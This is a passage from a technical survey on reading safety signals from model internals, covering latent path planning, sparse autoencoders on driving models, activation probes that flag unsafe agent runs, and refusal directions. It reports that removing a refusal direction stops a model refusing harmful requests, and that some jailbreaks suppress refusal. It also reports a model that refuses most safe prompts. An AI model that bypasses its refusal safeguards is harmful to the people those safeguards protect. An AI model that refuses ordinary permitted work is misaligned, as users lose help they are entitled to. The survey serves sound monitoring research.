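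Planning has two stages. In the first, the system changes the code just enough to increase the margin at a set rate. In the second, it adjusts individual points on the decoded path until they are all safe. Earlier methods make only the second kind of adjustment, which can push a path out of a forbidden area but rarely turns it into a different route. If a new obstacle blocks the whole route, these methods may leave the robot safe but far from its goal.

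Zhang and colleagues tested the method on point navigation, a maze and a robot arm, with three new sets of forbidden areas for each. All the final paths were safe, and between 82 and 100 percent reached the goal. The three earlier methods were almost always safe too, but reached the goal in at most 53 percent of runs.

Both stages were necessary. With the third set of forbidden areas in each domain, steering the latent code alone gave safe paths in only 10 to 20 percent of runs, although nearly all runs reached the goal. Adjusting the path alone always gave safe paths but reached the goal in 0 to 53 percent of runs. The adjustment therefore made the final path safe, and steering the latent code helped by providing a better route to start from.

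The selection effect also appears in random search, which reached the goal in at most 36 percent of runs. This method drew 64 codes, kept the one with the largest margin and then adjusted its path. The margin comes from the decoded path and a known function, so picking the highest value doesn't exploit errors in a learned risk estimate. But the margin doesn't measure whether a path reaches the goal, and the path with the most clearance may not. Plain gradient ascent on the margin reached the goal in 68 to 92 percent of runs, and the full method did so in 82 to 98 percent.

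The method needs a formula for safety, which is available for a known forbidden area but not for overheated wax or a spilled bag of sweets. It guarantees only the safety of the points on the planned path, and the arm could stray from that path. These points are positions of the arm's hand, so its elbow could still hit something. The theory for the first stage assumes that some small change to the code always improves an unsafe path, which training encourages but doesn't ensure.

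The small latent space also keeps the computation manageable. The first stage estimates the gradient by changing one coordinate at a time and decoding after each change, which took 0.35 to 4.5 seconds per run. The time grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so a 544-dimensional code would take 136 times as long as a four-dimensional one. Backpropagation through the decoder could avoid most of that increase, but Zhang and colleagues have tested the method only on codes of four or fewer dimensions.

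## Trajectory and language models with many dimensions

Many models that predict traffic or write text have no short latent code. An engineer who wants to read risk from such a model has to work with its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

### Designed codes and ordinary activations

The code of a CVAE is a bottleneck whose size the designer chooses. An engineer can draw new codes from a known distribution, decode them and compute their costs.

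Ordinary activations have none of these properties. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 2,560 numbers in every layer, so a text of 16,384 tokens has about 1.5 billion activations. Information about danger can take many routes through them, because each token's activations can depend on those of all earlier tokens. Training does not give the activations a distribution that is easy to sample from, and a slice that varies two coordinates would consist mostly of vectors that the network never produces.

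The cost map therefore has no direct equivalent here. Researchers have instead rewritten activations as long lists of features, learned a single direction from labels, or summarised how activations change over a whole conversation.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have to represent a left turn, braking and a crowded street. The network can give these features the directions $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate then changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning.

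The features are still recoverable if few of them occur together. A left turn of strength 1 gives the activations $(1,0)$, whose dot products with the three directions are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Setting negative values to zero leaves the correct answer, $(1,0,0)$. With a left turn and braking together, the same calculation gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which identifies the right features but halves their strength.

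A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from recorded activations, without labels. It converts an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Training reduces the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, sometimes with a penalty on the size of $f$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the latent direction of one feature.

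In *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Wayformer, which takes a road map, traffic signals and the recent movements of road users, and predicts several possible paths for one vehicle. They used a half-sized version trained on four public driving datasets. Wayformer's encoder passes a summary of the scene to its decoder as 12,288 numbers. The researchers' autoencoder rewrites these as 49,152 features, at most 128 of which are active in any scene. After training, 26,999 of the features were active in at least one scene.

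The rewriting loses some information. When the decoder received the rebuilt summary instead of the original, the closest of its new paths was on average 26 centimetres from the path it had previously ranked first. That is small compared with Wayformer's average error of 135 centimetres against real paths, but it can matter in a near miss. The path now ranked first may also have moved further, because the measure uses only the closest new path.

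### Altering one feature at a time

To interpret a feature, Motzkus and colleagues looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly. Feature 7828 seemed to represent a slight right turn along a lane, and feature 21952 dense traffic. Feature 23899 appeared specific to a single scenario, which suggests overfitting. Other features had no clear meaning, and no dataset provides correct labels to check the interpretations against. The strongest examples also don't show what a feature represents when it is only weakly active.

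The researchers then tested feature 6958, whose strongest examples were all left turns. They raised its value, rebuilt the scene summary and ran the decoder. In their examples, the predicted paths swung left regardless of the scene. Across the dataset, changing this feature moved the predictions much further than changing the others they tried.

This is good evidence that Wayformer's output depends on the feature. The comparison with other features serves as a control, but it measures only how far the paths moved, not whether they moved left or stayed on the road. The evidence that they moved left comes from the examples. Whether a left turn leads to a collision depends on the scene, as it does for walking pace at RAP's two crossings.

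In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) address danger more directly by studying planners that score each candidate path for collision avoidance, traffic-light compliance and other qualities. They set a feature to its average value and record how much each score changes, which links features directly to those qualities. They report that, without retraining, suppressing features associated with errors helped the planners avoid collisions, obey traffic lights and stay on the drivable road. The reliable improvements are those measured in scenes that were not used to choose the features.

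A high score for recovering a known quantity can be less impressive when the model receives that quantity as an input. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses a single camera. Without using labels, they grouped features that tended to be active together, and the groups distinguished left, right and straight routes with 98.3 percent accuracy. However, the planner receives the route instruction as an input, so its activations were likely to contain it.

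To measure how much the features depend on the camera, Gagvani and colleagues combined 9,000 images with different route instructions and past motions. The image accounted for 14.3 percent of the variance in the features by itself and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs. The other two-thirds or so did not depend on the image, which is where a pedestrian would appear. The researchers also report that turning single features up or down steadily changed braking, curvature and sideways movement. A hazard readout would need the same test with collision cost as the outcome.

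### A supervised direction for harmful agent runs

An engineer who has labels can fit a direction directly to danger, without using the list of features. Jiao and Anderson's *Agent Safety from Within* (September 2026) does this for language-model agents, which use software tools to send messages, edit files or make payments. A trajectory here is the full record of a run, including the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the agent's actions and the results. It counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe.

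Their method, TACIT, passes the record through a frozen language model. At layer $l$, it takes either the last token's activations or the average over all tokens, and rescales each coordinate to give $\tilde h_l(\tau)$ for trajectory $\tau$. As in the hazard probes, a logistic regression then turns $u_l\cdot\tilde h_l(\tau)+c_l$ into a probability that the trajectory is unsafe, where $u_l$ is the fitted direction and $c_l$ is a constant.

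The language model that reads the record can be different from the one that acted. Some of the test runs came from agents based on GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations TACIT does not use. It therefore measures how a second model represents a recorded run, which may differ from how the agent represented it.

The choice of layer made only a modest difference. In Qwen3-4B, validation macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes) peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at layer 36. Jiao and Anderson chose the layer on validation data and used the test data once. The test score was 80.7, so trying many layers had inflated the validation score very little.

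The six benchmarks, R-Judge, TraceSafe, ATBench, ASSEBench, OpenAgentSafety and AgentDojo, supplied 9,487 trajectories, 3,996 of them unsafe. The evaluation compared TACIT with guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The first column of results below shows TACIT's performance after it was trained on other trajectories from the same six benchmarks. For the second column, it was trained only on the five benchmarks other than the one being tested.

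| Average macro-F1 | Familiar benchmarks | Benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer readout, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer readout, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The multi-layer readout combines selected coordinates from several layers. Both columns use the same released guard models, but their scores differ slightly because the second column uses all the trajectories instead of a test portion.

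TACIT loses most of its lead on new benchmarks, where the linear probe is 1.5 points ahead of the best guard with Qwen and 2.8 points behind it with Llama. On TraceSafe, the Qwen probe's score falls from 77.5 to 41.7. Safe and unsafe runs are almost equally common there, so random guessing would score about 50.

The guards were also at a disadvantage in the first column because they used one fixed decision rule for every benchmark. With thresholds tuned to each benchmark, the best guard reached 65.5. Jiao and Anderson provide a fairer comparison by fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B on TACIT's training data. The linear probe scored 3.5 points less than the fine-tuned model, and the multi-layer readout scored 2.0 points more. The activations therefore contain most of what full training can extract, and reading them takes much less compute. A simple classifier on the text itself, like the raw-input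 control for hazard probes, would show how much of this performance depends on the language model.

Another experiment separates information in the activations from information that the output uses. Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of runs with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe run of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called lacked important details. In one pair, an agent enters a user's login details into a function with two inputs. The inputs are called "username" and "password" in the safe version and "u" and "p" in the unsafe one.

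The guards' own outputs ranked the unsafe member of a pair higher no more often than chance. A direction fitted to the guards' internal activations ranked held-out pairs correctly up to 94 percent of the time, and up to 98 percent in general-purpose models. When the same details were missing from a tool the agent never called, accuracy was only 54 percent, so the direction did not just detect a poor description somewhere in the text. But the held-out pairs contained the same two kinds of edit as the training pairs, so the result may not extend to other unsafe uses of tools.

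### Comparing whole paths of activations

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, summarise a whole run, with the aim of comparing the safety of different language models without making them generate answers. They use recorded conversations of four kinds: ordinary requests (benign, $B$), attempts to get around the model's safety training (jailbreak, $J$), the same attempts with every reply replaced by a refusal ($R$), and the harmful request stated plainly ($P$). The method has these steps:

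1. Just before each reply, record the last token's activations and average them within the lower, middle and upper layers. A conversation then becomes a path $h_1,h_2,\dots$ in each group of layers.
2. Fit principal components to the benign activations. With $\mu$ as their mean and $U$ as the matrix of the leading components, the part of $h_t$ that these components can't reproduce is
$$e_t=(h_t-\mu)-UU^\top(h_t-\mu).$$
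3. Compute the angle between the next step, $h_{t+1}-h_t$, and $e_t$. An angle below 90 degrees means that the path is moving further from the benign subspace.
4. Divide each path into sections by the distance travelled. In each section, compare the angles under two conditions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an equal mixture of them. Adding up the sections and averaging over the layer groups gives the separability, JSS.

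Step 2 keeps information that a PCA plot would discard. This makes sense because the average paths of COCONUT's correct and incorrect runs nearly coincided in such a plot. However, the angle doesn't depend on the length of a step, so a tiny movement away from benign activations counts as much as a large one.

The final score for a model is

$$\frac12\,\frac{\mathrm{JSS}(J,B)}{\mathrm{JSS}(P,B)}+\frac12\,\frac{\min_s\mathrm{JSS}_s(J,R)}{\max_s\mathrm{JSS}_s(J,R)},$$

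where $s$ runs over the sections. The first term is large if a disguised attack separates from benign conversation as clearly as a plain harmful request does. The second is close to 1 if jailbreaks and refusals stay equally distinct throughout.

Lin and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with red-team tests, in which attackers try to elicit harmful answers, for more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies. They report strong agreement at less than 1 percent of the usual cost, though agreement weakened somewhat as they included more models. The numbers in their appendix show less agreement. Across 35 models, the two terms combined have a Kendall correlation of only about 0.1 with the listed overall safety scores, which means the two measures put about 55 percent of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest combined score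 of the 35 but the third-highest safety score. The plots that show close agreement compare models within smaller groups, and may scale the scores differently.

The rankings also depend on the recorded attacks. The average Kendall correlation between attack datasets was 0.54, which means that rankings from two datasets put about 77 percent of model pairs in the same order. N-GLARE may be useful for comparing versions of one model, but the appendix provides little evidence that it can reliably compare unrelated models.

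Its value as an early warning is also mixed. When the researchers fine-tuned a model towards safer answers, the separation between jailbreaks and refusals changed before the refusal rate did in 74 percent of cases, typically by about four training steps. It changed before the rate of unsafe answers did in 45 percent of cases and afterwards in 48 percent.

### Building the safety variable into the model

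A designer can add a safety signal to a model instead of searching for one in a finished model. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a module halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The module computes a number $z_0$ from the prompt and sets a safety bit $s$ to 1 if $z_0$ is positive and to 0 otherwise. The upper layers receive this bit and some random bits.

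In training, the module first learned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe from 18,000 examples of each. The upper layers then learned from 9,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when $s=1$ and a refusal when $s=0$. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the model had to use the bit $s$ to choose between answering and refusing.

The switch is reliable only for turning refusal on. With the bit set to 0 by hand, the model refused every prompt in XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. With the bit set to 1, it still refused 39 percent of the unsafe prompts, close to the original model's 42 percent. The original refusal mechanism evidently still operates outside the new bit, so the model can refuse even when $s=1$.

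The module is also less of a bottleneck than a CVAE's code. When the model is in use, the additional bits are random and contain nothing about the prompt, so the request's content has to reach the upper layers by another route. In the researchers' tests, changing those bits affected only wording and style.

The automatic setting was much less useful than the manual one. It refused 99.5 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts but answered only about 32 percent of the safe ones, many of which contain alarming words. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process. The average success rate of attacks fell from 24.1 to about 2.2 percent. However, attacks that appended a misleading suffix to questions from AdversarialQA succeeded 18.6 to 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for an ordinarily fine-tuned model. The range given in the paper's abstract, 0 to 0.7 percent,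 excludes this case.

General ability also declined, with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falling from 36.1 to 24.0 percent. Feng and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the lack of mathematics in their training data. They tested only this one-billion-parameter model. Like AnySafe's projector, the safety bit makes a chosen quantity easy to read, but it is only as reliable as the examples that define that quantity.

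### One direction or several

The best-known evidence for a single safety direction comes from work on refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing one direction from a language model's activations stopped it refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. Because these are interventions, they show that the output depends on the direction. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) builds on this result by taking one refusal direction per layer and strengthening refusal when the activations already point that way.

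A direction that is enough to change the behaviour may not be the only one. *Minionese* also describes 2025 work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal. Two engineers could therefore find different directions that both work, without either being the single axis of refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) tests how much refusal depends on one direction $r$ of length 1 by removing it from the activations $h$, which become $h-(h\cdot r)r$. In three language models, refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell almost to zero, but 30 to 50 percent of refusals remained for requests that a model should decline for reasons other than safety. Each category of these requests had only 47 prompts, chosen because one of the three models had originally refused them, so the percentages are rough, but the difference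 is too large to be mostly noise.

Zhao and colleagues, in 2025 work that *Minionese* summarises, found separate directions for refusal and harmfulness. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still indicated a harmful request. A readout of harmfulness could catch those attacks, which a readout of the refusal direction would miss.

Jiao and Anderson also found two nearly perpendicular directions within harm, one for unsafe tool use and one for harmful content, such as instructions for weaponising a drone. To check whether unstable estimates could explain this result, they estimated each direction twice, using separate halves of the data. The two estimates had cosine similarities of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, which makes instability an unlikely explanation.

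However, the two kinds of harm came from different benchmarks, and their control for this is weaker than it looks. Within ATBench, they removed the direction that separates all unsafe runs from safe ones, then fitted a readout to each kind of harm. Each readout had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own kind of harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. If the removed direction is the difference between the average unsafe and average safe activations, removing it forces the remaining differences for the two kinds to point in opposite directions. In that case, the method itself produces the AUCs below 0.5. The AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78 still show that the two kinds differ consistently.

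One direction may be enough for a narrow behaviour, such as refusing openly harmful requests, but the evidence favours several directions for anything as broad as safety. A single score can then miss many hazards. Suppose each hazard shifts the activations by three standard deviations along some direction, and the engineer accepts false alarms in 1 percent of safe cases. If all hazards share one direction, a score along it detects 75 percent of them. With two equally common hazards in perpendicular directions, the sum of the two coordinates detects 42 percent, while separate thresholds with the same overall false-alarm rate detect 67 percent. With ten such hazards, the sum detects 8 percent and separate thresholds detect 47 percent.

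The engineer can still report one number, such as the largest of the ten coordinates, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. That number is no longer a linear function of the activations, and it requires labelled examples of every hazard. TACIT's linear probe adds up the evidence for its two kinds of harm, which loses little when there are only two. A hazard whose direction is perpendicular to both would not change the probe's score.
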